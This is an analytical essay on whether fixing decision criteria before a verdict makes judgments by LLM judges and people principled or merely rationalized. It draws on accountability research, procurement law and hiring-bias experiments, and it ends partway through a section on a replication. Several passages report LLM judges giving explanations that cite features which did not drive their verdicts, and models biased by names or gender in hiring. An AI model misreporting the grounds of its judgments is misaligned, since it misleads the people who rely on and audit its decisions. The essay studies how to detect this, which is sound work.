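# Stating Decision Criteria First: Does It Make AI Judgments More Principled or More Rationalized?

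## What it means to state criteria first, and how to tell a principle from a rationalization

Criteria-first judgment means saying what will count in a decision before making it. Hiring panels and public purchasers work this way, and people now ask AI models to do the same when grading essays, ranking answers or choosing between applicants. The criteria are meant to determine the decision, but they may only provide presentable reasons for one made on other grounds.

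Recruiters increasingly use AI models, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). Suppose a police department with one vacancy gives a model two applications and tells it to list the criteria that matter for the job and then choose. The model lists street experience and education, writes that experience matters somewhat more in police work, and picks applicant A, who has more of it. A principle may have produced that answer. But the model could have written the same answer if something in A's file, such as the name, had tilted it toward A from the start, and it had ranked experience first because A had more of it. Psychologists who asked people to choose between two candidates for police chief had to distinguish between the same two explanations.

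A criterion is a feature that ought to count for or against an option, such as accuracy, price or years of experience. Its weight is how much it counts in the overall verdict. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge has to apply, often with a description of what earns each score. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that is used to score, compare or rank texts, people or options. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), one common reason to give an LLM judge a rubric is to direct it to specific properties instead of letting it choose what to consider.

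A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes each token from everything already in its context. Here the context is the instruction, the two applications and whatever the model has written so far. Criteria written before the verdict can therefore influence it, as can a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. But the applications are in the context too, and in the police department's prompt they came before the criteria. Whatever in A's file makes the model favor A can also influence which criteria it chooses.

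### Where a preference gets in

The standard model of a verdict is a weighted sum. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, call it a paradigm of the classical theory of rational choice, and Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use the same formula for LLM judges:

total for an option = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …

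with one term for each criterion and weights that usually add up to 1. The option with the highest total wins.

In an invented example, applicant A scores 9 out of 10 on street experience and 4 on education, while applicant B scores 4 on street experience and 9 on education. They tie if the criteria have equal weight, and either of two small adjustments would put A ahead.

| What the judge does | Total for A | Total for B |
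|---|---|---|
| Weights both criteria at 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Weights experience at 0.6 and education at 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Keeps equal weights, raises A's education score from 4 to 6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Moving a tenth of the weight gives A a one-point lead, and so does adding two points to A's education score. The judge can also leave the totals tied and choose A anyway. A preference can therefore enter through the weights, the scores or the final decision. Fixing the criteria and their weights early prevents only the first.

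Weights bent to fit a preferred conclusion are hard to spot because each set, taken alone, looks like a reasonable policy. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) in which people assessed college applications. Some applicants had high college board scores and a mediocre school record, others had the reverse, and photographs showed some as Black and some as White. Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rate board scores as more important when the Black applicant's board scores were low, and the school record as more important when the Black applicant's school record was mediocre. An admissions officer could defend either ranking, but not switching between them to the Black applicant's disadvantage, and that switch is visible only when cases are compared.

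A criterion missing from the list has a weight of zero, so adding one late is another way of changing the weights. *Acmite* (2026), a paper on reducing gender bias in language models, gives an example in which a model had to continue a story about a woman and a man with identical scores at every stage of an interview and no job-relevant difference between them. In the continuation, the committee holds one more interview, on problem-solving and cultural fit, and hires the woman for her innovative approach. One continuation is weak evidence about real hiring, since the model may have added the interview to give the story an ending, but it shows how a new criterion can be introduced to break a tie.

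Distortions in the scores are harder to notice. Psychologists have long documented a halo effect in human ratings, where a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. In the invented example, a halo effect would look like A's education score rising from 4 to 6 because A's record on the street is so impressive. Like earlier work, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the LLM judge score one criterion at a time rather than all at once. That seems sensible, but it only stops one score from influencing another. If the applicant's name sways the judge, it can still do so on every criterion.

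### Early, blind and binding

"Criteria first" covers three conditions that can hold separately. Criteria are early if the judge states them before the verdict, blind if the judge states them without knowing the particular case, and binding if the judge cannot revise or drop them afterwards. The police department's prompt ensures only that the criteria are early. If a manager writes a job advertisement around a favourite candidate and then applies it strictly, the criteria are early and binding but not blind. To keep bias out, prior commitment must be both blind and binding, meaning that the judge fixes the criteria and weights before learning the facts that could tempt anyone to bend them.

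Simon and colleagues in effect tested criteria that are early and blind but not binding. Before seeing any job offers, 80 undergraduates rated how desirable various features of a job would be, and how important commute, office, vacation and salary were. They then read two offers, each better on two of the four dimensions, and chose one. One job was also in a lively neighbourhood and the other in a dull industrial one, which was enough to sway most students. When the students rated everything again, they found the features of the job they had chosen more desirable than before, and those of the rejected job less so. Their importance ratings had also shifted in favour of the chosen job on every dimension except salary.

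That could be ordinary self-justification after a choice. So in a second experiment the researchers removed the neighbourhoods and told another 80 students to hold off deciding, because one of the companies might be bought out. They collected the new ratings before asking anyone which way they leaned. The ratings had already begun to shift, but clearly so only among the students who went on to choose one of the two companies; among those who chose the other, the shift at that stage was too small to be statistically reliable, and commute was the only dimension whose importance changed significantly. The result is less consistent than the first, but some of the shift did come before the decision, when it can influence the choice.

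A language model is easier to blind than a person, because the department can ask for the criteria in one conversation and send the applications in another. Binding a model is harder, because nothing in a prompt forces later tokens to be consistent with earlier ones. Tapwal and colleagues try to partly bind the model with an evidence lock. The model first writes notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and then has to score from those notes without editing them or adding new evidence. The lock is meant to keep the model from adjusting scores to fit a conclusion it already favors, which it could still do if only the weights were fixed.

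European procurement law is stricter about stating criteria first than most hiring panels are, but a Belgian dispute shows what it can still allow. In 2012 the Flemish Region invited bids for a large housing survey and announced two criteria, quality and price, each worth 50 points out of 100. The evaluation committee graded the quality of the four bids as high, satisfactory or low, gave three of them "high", and then compared prices. Ipsos Belgium won with a bid of €913,570, the lowest of those three. The lowest bid overall, about €843,000, was graded "low" for quality and came last. Dimarso sued after its bid was graded "high" for quality but had the highest price.

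In *TNS Dimarso NV v Vlaams Gewest* (2016), the European Court of Justice restated that a purchaser must clearly define its criteria and their weights from the beginning, and cannot change the weights during the procedure. The purchaser should also, in principle, settle its scoring method before opening the bids, to avoid any risk of favouritism. It need not publish that method, but the method may not alter the announced weights. The court wrote that the three-grade scale in this case appeared capable of giving price decisive weight, and left the Belgian court to check whether the purchaser had respected the 50/50 split.

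In a weighted sum, the gap between two options is the difference in their scores on each criterion, multiplied by that criterion's weight and added up. The three bids rated "high" on quality had the same quality score, so price alone decided among them, even though quality carried half the weight. A judge who cannot change the weights can still get much the same effect by choosing how finely to score, even without intending to.

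### Reasons that did not do the work

Rationalization is giving reasons for a verdict when those reasons did not produce it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis define it more narrowly. For them, a person rationalizes when some factor that is not evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads the person to favour it. The same factor then biases the person's search for a justification, and the justification never mentions that factor. In their example, a newspaper seller hands Dana a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill. She reasons that a man who cannot count change should not sell newspapers, that last week's paper was wet, and that everyone keeps wrong change anyway. If she had seen a stranger pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

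They offer two questions to diagnose such cases. Without these justifications, would the person have stayed about as confident, whether for other reasons or for none? And without the preference, would the person have found these justifications too weak? Answering yes to both suggests rationalization, though by the philosophers' own account it does not prove it, and a no does not rule it out. For example, someone who badly wants a conclusion will occasionally find an argument good enough to convince an unbiased person, and then the answer to the second question is no.

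Both questions are mostly thought experiments when a person makes the decision, but anyone can test them on a model. The department can rule out experience as a criterion and see whether the model still picks A, now citing "leadership". It can also take the name off A's file and see whether experience still outranks education. The idea of rationalization can be applied without deciding whether a model has desires or sincerity. Tapwal and colleagues define a rationalized explanation purely by its causes, as a persuasive text that cites features that were not causally responsible for the decision.

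Stating criteria first does not necessarily prevent rationalization, because rationalization can begin before the verdict. For Schwitzgebel and Ellis, the reasoning comes after the person *favours* the conclusion, which may be well before they announce it or even realise they favour it. *Antecedent rationalization* (2020) describes people who feel drawn to an act they have no good reason for and, before acting, adopt whatever half-belief would make it reasonable. Simon and Holyoak (2020) argue in *Ex ante coherence shifts* that people distort the attributes of their options until one looks superior, and that this distortion drives the choice. They rely on the same kind of evidence as the job-offer experiments.

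Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A clever arguer hired by the owner of box B writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the lines above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer lists all the signs for both boxes and only then writes an estimate at the bottom. The two finished sheets can read much alike, but the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid him, since no sign on either box could have changed it. A language model writes from top to bottom, so its conclusion does come last, but that order doesn't show what determined the conclusion.

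Invented reasons can still be useful. Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that our instincts and habits contain true beliefs and useful desires that we have never put into words, and that making up a reason for what we did can extract some of that information and improve later reasoning. He calls this a useful fiction. If he is right, a criterion that began as an excuse for hiring A might be a good one. Whether it has become a principle depends on whether the department applies it next time, when it favours somebody else.

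### Three tests of a principled judgment

The causes of a model's verdict are mostly hidden, and its explanation is a poor guide to them. Studies that Tapwal and colleagues review have measured how often models' reasoning omits the cue that changed their answer. The remaining test is to vary the inputs and see whether the verdict changes. A principled judgment follows from the stated criteria, stays the same when irrelevant cues change, and is the same in like cases.

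An irrelevant cue is information that should not affect the verdict, such as an applicant's gender or a label saying who wrote a text. Tapwal and colleagues formalize the first requirement as cue invariance. If the evidence X is fixed and only the cue C changes, the probability of each verdict r must stay the same, Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X), and so must the measurable properties of the explanation, on average. The condition covers explanations because a judge can keep its verdict and still change its reasons to suit the cue. They describe the condition as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. For example, a judge who tossed a coin to decide between every pair of applicants would meet the requirement on verdicts.

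The coin-tosser fails the requirement that the verdict follow from the criteria. An outsider given the criteria, weights and scores should be able to work out who won. This check can detect a preference that enters at the final step, but not skewed weights or inflated scores, because each adjusted row of the table above still adds up.

It can also fail an honest judge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 317 million real judgments of creative work, from merged code to accepted papers and prize-winning stories, to compare how well a model can predict them from written criteria and from the texts themselves. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria that could be put into words captured at least 85% of the shared preference. The remainder was largest in peer review and creative writing. The paper does not claim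 that all of the remainder is tacit knowledge, which people share but cannot spell out. Still, an editor whose choice departs from the rubric may be responding to something real that the rubric lacks. If editors have to justify every choice by the rubric, they always have a reason to inflate a score.

Comparing similar cases can reveal whether someone adjusted the weights to fit a preferred answer. If a department ranked experience above education when A had the experience, it should do the same next month when the applicant with the experience is someone it likes less. Simon and Spiller (2016), in *The Elasticity of Preferences*, had people repeat the same choice after six to eight weeks. People's preferences for the attributes had shifted to support their first choice, but by then had returned nearly to where they started. The preferences then shifted again to support the second choice,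 whichever option that was.

When a model scores many people, an analyst can check statistically whether it treats like cases alike. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) did this for freelancers' profiles with a regression that estimates how much each characteristic adds to the model's score, separately by gender, ethnic origin and level of education. The model did not weigh the characteristics the same way for everyone, which a single verdict could not have shown. For instance, it appeared to treat candidates with only a bachelor's degree more leniently on some criteria.

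The test's weak point is deciding which cases are alike. A department that favored experience in March and education in April can say that the April vacancy was a different sort of job, and it may be right. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds the same problem in legal reasoning by analogy, because in hard cases, which least resemble any precedent, a judge can pick whichever analogy suits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that systems built on general principles have this problem too, and to a worse degree. In practice, the test is strongest when someone can construct the comparison case by swapping the two applicants' strengths and leaving everything else unchanged.

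A judgment can pass all three tests and still rest on bad criteria. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes the Amazon résumé-ranking model, reported in 2018, that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". If a company had written that deduction into its rubric and applied it to every résumé, the verdicts would follow from the stated criteria and be consistent across similar cases. The cue test would catch the rule only if somebody had already decided that membership of a women's chess club must not count, and none of the three tests provides a way to decide that.

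## How the duty to justify a judgment changes it in people

Having to answer to somebody might make a judge more principled. If a police department's hiring panel knows it must explain its choice to the city council, it may read the files more carefully and avoid reasons it would be embarrassed to give. But it may also hire whichever applicant is easiest to defend.

Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify a judgment to someone else. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) breaks it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules, and with what consequences for falling short. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) points out that no evaluation has to take place, as long as the person thinks one might.

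The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done more than anyone to build a research programme on how having to justify a judgment changes it. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarizes the 1985 essay in which he set out that programme. At the time, psychologists mostly studied people as information processors working alone. Tetlock proposed also studying people as politicians who want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to.

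*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes three ways people respond to having to justify a judgment, on the assumption that they avoid thinking harder than they need to. If they know what the audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, they adopt the audience's. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. If they have already taken a position, they mostly look for reasons they were right, which is called bolstering.

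### Before or after, known or unknown

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments to find when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Its central answer, as Hall and colleagues summarize it, is that people think most carefully, and usually judge better, when they learn *before* forming a view that they will answer to an audience whose opinion they do not know. Lerner and Tetlock also thought it mattered whether the audience is interested in how people reached a judgment or only in the result, and whether it has a legitimate reason to ask. These conditions are narrow, and Tetlock told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that accountability virtually always influences how people make decisions, "but it's not always good."

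In an experiment on the timing of accountability, published in 1983, Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case. Some started with the incriminating material and others with the exonerating material. Those who did not expect to justify their conclusions showed a primacy effect: what they read first influenced them more than what they read later. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that accountability eliminated this effect and improved people's memory of the evidence, but only if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their conclusions. Those who learned this afterwards were as attached to their first impressions as people who expected no questions.

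This seems to be because people who expected questions took in more of the later evidence, as their improved memory suggests. The others had already interpreted that evidence to fit a first impression, and being careful afterwards could not recover what they had missed.

People reading a case file don't always give more weight to early evidence, though. *Law and order effects* reports an experiment in which 407 law students read about a murder with the evidence in various orders, and late evidence had more influence on how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty. This does not contradict Tetlock's result about timing, but it means a court could not assume it has the primacy bias that he found a way to correct.

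*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) found the same dependence on timing in a task with right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and predicted their answers to other items. Accountability made the predictions more accurate and brought participants' confidence closer to how often they were right, but again only if they were told they would be accountable before they saw the evidence. This supports the theory better than the murder case, where nobody could say which verdict was correct, though both experiments come from Tetlock's own group.

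Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger compared the three strategies in one experiment. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants knew that their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's views, some knew that the person was consistently liberal, and some knew that the person was consistently conservative.

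Everyone learned this at the start. Half of the participants then wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on rating scales, and the other half marked their opinions first.

Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got a 1. Someone who felt torn between the horror of some crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person got a 3. A 5 required combining those considerations into a qualified position. The opinions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

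| Audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinions marked first | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, opinions marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When the audience's views were unknown, having to explain themselves raised the complexity of people's thoughts by about half a point if they had not yet marked an opinion, but lowered it by a quarter of a point if they had. Those who had already marked an opinion were bolstering it. Taking a position was not enough to cause this, since people who expected no audience wrote equally complex thoughts before and after marking their opinions. However, this mostly liberal group did list more liberal thoughts afterward, so some kinds of one-sidedness may not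 require an audience.

The last two columns show that people who marked their opinions right away hardly moved toward a known audience, while people who wrote down their thoughts first shifted toward the listener's views, whether the listener was liberal or conservative. The researchers had expected people to drift toward the audience more or less automatically, whether or not they had time to think. When the researchers adjusted for the content of the written thoughts, the effect of the audience shrank but did not disappear. So people seem to have reasoned their way toward the listener, probably by imagining how that person saw the issue.

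Writing reasons before a verdict does not necessarily keep the verdict honest. A few minutes of writing made people more balanced when they could not guess what the listener wanted to hear, and more accommodating when they could. In both cases the reasons came first and probably influenced the opinion, but in the second case the reasons had themselves been influenced by what people thought the listener wanted to hear.

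The experiment is a limited test of good judgment because complex reasoning isn't necessarily accurate, and capital punishment has no agreed correct answer to check it against. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only 2.05 for complexity, well below the score for seeing two sides of a question.

Much less evidence exists on whether the demand for reasons has to seem legitimate. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that changing a word or two can change how people interpret a demand. For example, "we ask that you explain" is a request, while "you will be required to explain" is an order. Similarly, "help us to understand why you see things as you do" conveys curiosity, but "defend your views" sounds accusatory. People react badly to systems of control that treat them as lazy or incompetent, so a hostile demand might plausibly lead to less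 honest thinking and more self-protection. But Patil and colleagues say researchers have yet to fully investigate how these signals affect decisions.

### When the duty to explain makes judgment worse

Having to justify a judgment can make it worse, even when people learn early that they must do so and don't know what their audience thinks. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with 160 undergraduates who had to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. All of them learned how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Some also learned irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated one person for longer than two months. In earlier tests, at least 80% of a separate group of students had rated each of these details as useless for the prediction.

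The researchers told the students to predict 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley, if they felt they had no useful information. The distance of a prediction from 3.0 therefore indicates how much the students used what they knew. When they knew only Robert's study hours, the distance was 0.58 among students who expected no questions and 0.62 among those who expected an interview about how they had formed their impressions. When they also had the useless details, the distances fell to 0.32 and 0.11, so the students who expected an interview made hardly any use of the study hours.

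Psychologists call this the dilution effect. It appeared again in the same experiment when students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Useless details, such as an IQ of 110 and a skiing injury, moved unaccountable students' judgments closer to the midpoint of an 11-point scale, from 2.35 points away to 1.45. Accountable students' judgments moved from 2.55 points away to 0.45.

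When the researchers added evidence that *was* useful, such as Robert's enjoyment of his courses, the students who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the others. They were therefore not simply staying near the middle of the scale to avoid being very wrong. But they treated almost any detail as grounds for a prediction. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial, and a third that someone who plays sports has a lot of energy and would do well.

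Accountability led these students to add criteria to the weighted sum. They gave each useless detail some weight, which left less for study hours. Considering everything had helped people in the murder case, where all of the evidence was relevant and the danger was ignoring half of it. More complex thinking statistically accounted for some of the extra dilution among accountable students, but not clearly all of it.

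Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to their own interpretation. In ordinary conversation people don't bring up irrelevant facts, so a student who hears from a psychologist that Robert plays tennis may reasonably infer that it matters. On that view the students were not being irrational, and accountability made them more cooperative listeners. This seems at least partly right, but the same inference could still mislead a hiring panel, because every application contains details that the panel didn't ask for and that somebody chose to include.

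A different problem comes up when all the facts are relevant but one option is easier to argue for. Suppose a third person, C, applies to the police department, with slightly less street experience and slightly less education than A. Nobody would hire C, so C's application should not affect the choice between A and B. But although the panel has learned nothing new about A or B, it can now argue for A on the grounds that A beats C on both criteria. It can't make the same argument for B, who has less street experience than C.

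Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others can make that other option more popular, which marketing researchers call the attraction effect, or the decoy effect. In 1989 Itamar Simonson proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences choose whatever they can support with the best reasons, and that a decoy supplies one. If so, the effect should be greater when people have to justify their choice to someone else, and he found that it tended to be. The same was true of the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular because it lies between two extremes. Being in the middle is a poor reason to buy something if you know what you want, but it is hard to criticize.

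Patil and colleagues describe a later study, by Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006), in which people who had to justify their *procedures* shifted their weights rapidly and fell for the decoy. Having to answer for how they decided made their weights less stable, which is close to the opposite of what one would hope for.

Experienced professionals do not necessarily do better, because they have particular people to please. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies. Account managers and researchers tend to have bosses who like numbers, while creative staff answer to people who value empathy and personal judgment. Participants privately judged 12 advertisements, received research data about them, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the data were and whether participants expected to answer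 for their predictions.

Accountable research and account staff gave the data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creatives gave it less weight than other creatives. Brown calls this policy bolstering, meaning that people favor the decision method their own constituency approves of. Both shifts can have been improvements only if research and account staff had been giving the data too little weight and creatives too much. Accountability also made everyone more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas it had made Tetlock and Boettger's students less confident.

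When the data were a poor guide, Brown's accountable participants noticed and relied more on their own judgment, so they were not just performing for their bosses. They were more discriminating than Robert's forecasters were about his tennis. But the experiment also shows that an audience can bias a verdict without wanting a particular one. No participant's boss was known to like advertisement number seven, but the bosses did like a certain kind of reason, and that was enough to change the weights participants used.

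### Judging the method or judging the result

If an audience can distort people's judgment by what it wants to hear, then what it asks about matters too. Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, regardless of how it turned out, while under outcome accountability they answer only for whether they were right. Most real systems mix the two.

Laboratory studies have mostly favored process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it produced better-calibrated probability judgments, meaning that events people call 70% likely happen closer to 70% of the time. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that it reduced people's tendency to keep putting resources into a failing course of action because they had already invested in it. Patil and colleagues list several other benefits, including more attentive judgments and a more thorough search for information.

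Stress and guidance are the two leading explanations for why people judge differently when they answer for their method than when they answer for the result. People who answer for their method are safe as long as it was defensible, which leaves them free to think. Those who answer for the result may have no control over it, and demanding a good result gives no guidance on how to get one. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared this demand to shouting "get a hit" at a batter.

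The same reasoning explains the result about sunk costs. If a manager has approved a project that is now losing money, and the board will judge only the result, spending more is the only way the manager might still be proved right. If the board will judge the decision process instead, the manager can stop the project and still give a good account of the decision. An older experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), described by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, is consistent with this explanation. Decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when they both had insecure jobs and faced a skeptical board.

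However, Patil and colleagues point out that laboratory experimenters who test process accountability usually don't tell participants which procedures count as good. The participants therefore don't know their audience's views, and people think most carefully in that situation anyway. Participants under outcome accountability often did know the standard, for instance that their answers would be compared with those of a statistical model or an expert. They also tended to get less respectful treatment, such as a cash bonus instead of an interview. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may therefore come from participants not knowing what their audience wants.

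Outside the laboratory, people usually know what standards their judgments have to meet. In 2007 the US Director of National Intelligence issued standards for intelligence analysts, which Tetlock and Mellers reproduce. An analyst has to describe how reliable the sources are, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically. Accuracy is also on the list, with the caveat that it can be hard to establish. These criteria are sensible, and an analyst who has read them knows what a report has to look like.

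Those who prefer outcome accountability worry mainly that judging the process degenerates into bureaucratic ritual, in which analysts spend their effort convincing superiors of how rigorous they have been. Those who prefer process accountability reply that people can manipulate outcomes too. When the food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers adjusted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, at a cost to the company. An intelligence unit could similarly raise its accuracy score by adding easy predictions.

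A rubric is a form of process accountability, and it makes the audience's views about as clear as they can be. It may still be a good idea, but the best results for process accountability come from people who had nothing like a rubric. A judge with a rubric has less need to anticipate objections and can instead make sure that the explanation mentions every item.

The effect also depends on the task. According to Patil and colleagues, de Langhe and colleagues (2011) found that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks where people had to take in a whole pattern at once. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a rule for adding up the evidence, similar to the weighted sum. People who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to follow the rule and looked for something better. Whether that was sensible depends on how good the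 rule was, but people who have to be right have a motive to abandon stated criteria whenever the criteria seem to point to the wrong answer.

The largest test took place outside the laboratory, in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, a hybrid of the two, or neither. Between August 2014 and June 2015, the tournament included 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities with written justifications and could update them until the question was settled.

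The researchers had noticed that nearly all earlier experiments lasted a single session and used tasks in which the experimenter already knew the right answer and the best way to reach it. By contrast, nobody knows the best way to forecast an event such as a missile test. The researchers gave both groups guidelines for good forecasting, such as finding comparable past events and checking how often they had turned out a certain way. They evaluated the process group on how well people used the guidelines and the outcome group only on accuracy.

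Accountable forecasters of every kind did better than unaccountable ones. But outcome accountability produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability, and the gap grew over the ten months. The researchers had suspected this might happen in the long run, because people who answer only for accuracy can experiment and drop guidelines that don't work. People who answer for following the guidelines have less reason to experiment, and may divert attention to monitoring their own thinking.

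Process accountability did have one clear benefit, though more for readers than for the forecasters themselves. Forecasters who had to explain their thinking shared knowledge more effectively, and people who read their explanations became more accurate. The hybrid group forecast more accurately than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a single comparison can't settle the question, because anyone who prefers process accountability can object that their version of it was too vague, too burdensome or a poor fit for the task. The tournament also differed from many judgments because its questions closed and forecasters found out whether they had been right. A hiring panel never learns how the applicant it rejected would have done, and no later event shows whether an essay grade was correct. When results arrive late or never,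 there is little to hold people accountable for except their process, which gives them opportunities to follow it for show.

### Owing reasons is not the same as having fixed criteria

Accountability gives people an incentive to have good reasons but leaves them free to choose which ones. A hiring panel that must justify its choice to the city council can still decide, right up to the meeting, whether to cite experience or education. Brown's advertising staff had the same freedom, as did Robert's forecasters, who could decide while reading that cheerfulness mattered.

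Prior commitment takes that freedom away, even without an audience. A panel could fix its weights before any applications arrive and follow them without telling anyone. A student who had decided in advance to count only study hours would have had to ignore Robert's tennis.

In the experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, the people who bolstered had committed themselves to an *opinion*, which is different from committing to criteria. A panel that has announced that it wants to hire A will respond to every question from the council by looking for more reasons to prefer A. If the panel has announced only its weights, it may become just as stubborn about them, but this does not help any particular applicant if it announced them before seeing the applications. Experiments in which people commit to their criteria before seeing the case test whether that difference is large enough to reduce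 bias in practice.

Fixed criteria may still need someone to enforce them. Participants in the study by Arkes and colleagues had a rule in front of them and departed from it when accuracy was at stake, and a panel that keeps its weights private can choose to ignore them. The council could ask to see the weights, the date the panel wrote them down, and the sum. This request is narrower than "Why did you choose A?", which invites the panel to produce its best argument.

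## What happens when people fix their criteria before seeing the case

The experiments that tested prior commitment most directly were about hiring a police chief. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen proposed that an evaluator who prefers a man for such a job can justify choosing him by deciding that the job requires whatever qualifications he has, without thinking less of a woman's qualifications.

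In the first experiment, 73 students evaluated applicants for police chief who had either street experience or formal education. The students rated education as more important when the male applicant had it than when he didn't, but made no such adjustment for a woman. The applicant's gender affected how much weight they gave education, but not how they rated the applicants' strengths and weaknesses. In another experiment, where the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants shifted their criteria in favor of women.

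The students who considered themselves most objective showed the most bias. Someone who has just ranked education first and then picked the educated applicant has what looks like proof of their own objectivity.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found similar behavior in six studies of hiring and college admissions, covering both gender and race. In what they call casuistry, people who favor a candidate because of gender or race inflate the value of that candidate's other qualifications, which lets them appear unbiased to others and to themselves. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022) describes the simplest version. People tended to choose a man for his experience when he had more experience and less education than the women he was competing with, and for his education when the reverse was true.

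Asking for criteria before the choice may be too late to prevent this. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) concluded that such justifications also arise naturally while people are still evaluating the candidates. A panel that reads the files before writing down its criteria may therefore choose criteria that fit a candidate it already prefers.

### Rating the criteria first

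In Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment, 117 people rated how important each criterion was for a police chief. Some did this before they knew who the applicant was, and the others did it after learning about the applicant. The men in the study then rated the applicants as follows.

| | Male applicant | Female applicant | Man's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the applicant first | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
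| Rated the criteria first | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

Rating the criteria first lowered the man's rating by about a point and raised the woman's by about three quarters of a point, which eliminated his advantage. But only some of the 117 participants were men, so each average comes from a few dozen people at most.

It is also unclear why the procedure worked, because the men who rated the criteria first differed from the others in two ways. They had put their criteria on record and may have felt bound by them. They also didn't yet know the applicant, so they had nobody to favor when they rated the criteria. To separate these two explanations, the experiment would have needed another group who rated the criteria first with the applicant's file already open. If that group had been as biased as the people who saw the applicant first, not knowing the applicant would be the better explanation.

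A hiring panel would act differently depending on whether fixing criteria first helps because the panel doesn't yet know the candidates or because it commits to the criteria. In the first case, the panel could use a list that somebody else wrote years ago, and nobody would have to commit to it. In the second, a panel that has already read the files could still improve its decision by declaring its weights before it discusses anyone.

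Rating criteria blind doesn't always keep the ratings from shifting. The students in the job-offer experiments by Simon and colleagues also gave their first ratings blind, and still changed them later. One possible reason for the difference is that people can respectably want a job for its lively neighborhood, but an evaluator who wants to hire the man because he is a man needs some other criterion to justify the choice. An evaluator who has already said how much education matters would find it hard to change that answer a few minutes later without noticing. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it.

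### A replication that partly reversed

Fifteen years later, Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues repeated some of this work with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science*. They combined materials from the first police chief experiment of 2005 and Study 3 of a 2007 paper, also by Uhlmann and Cohen. That study had reported that people relied more on their sexist beliefs after the researchers made them feel objective. The team registered its predictions before collecting the data.

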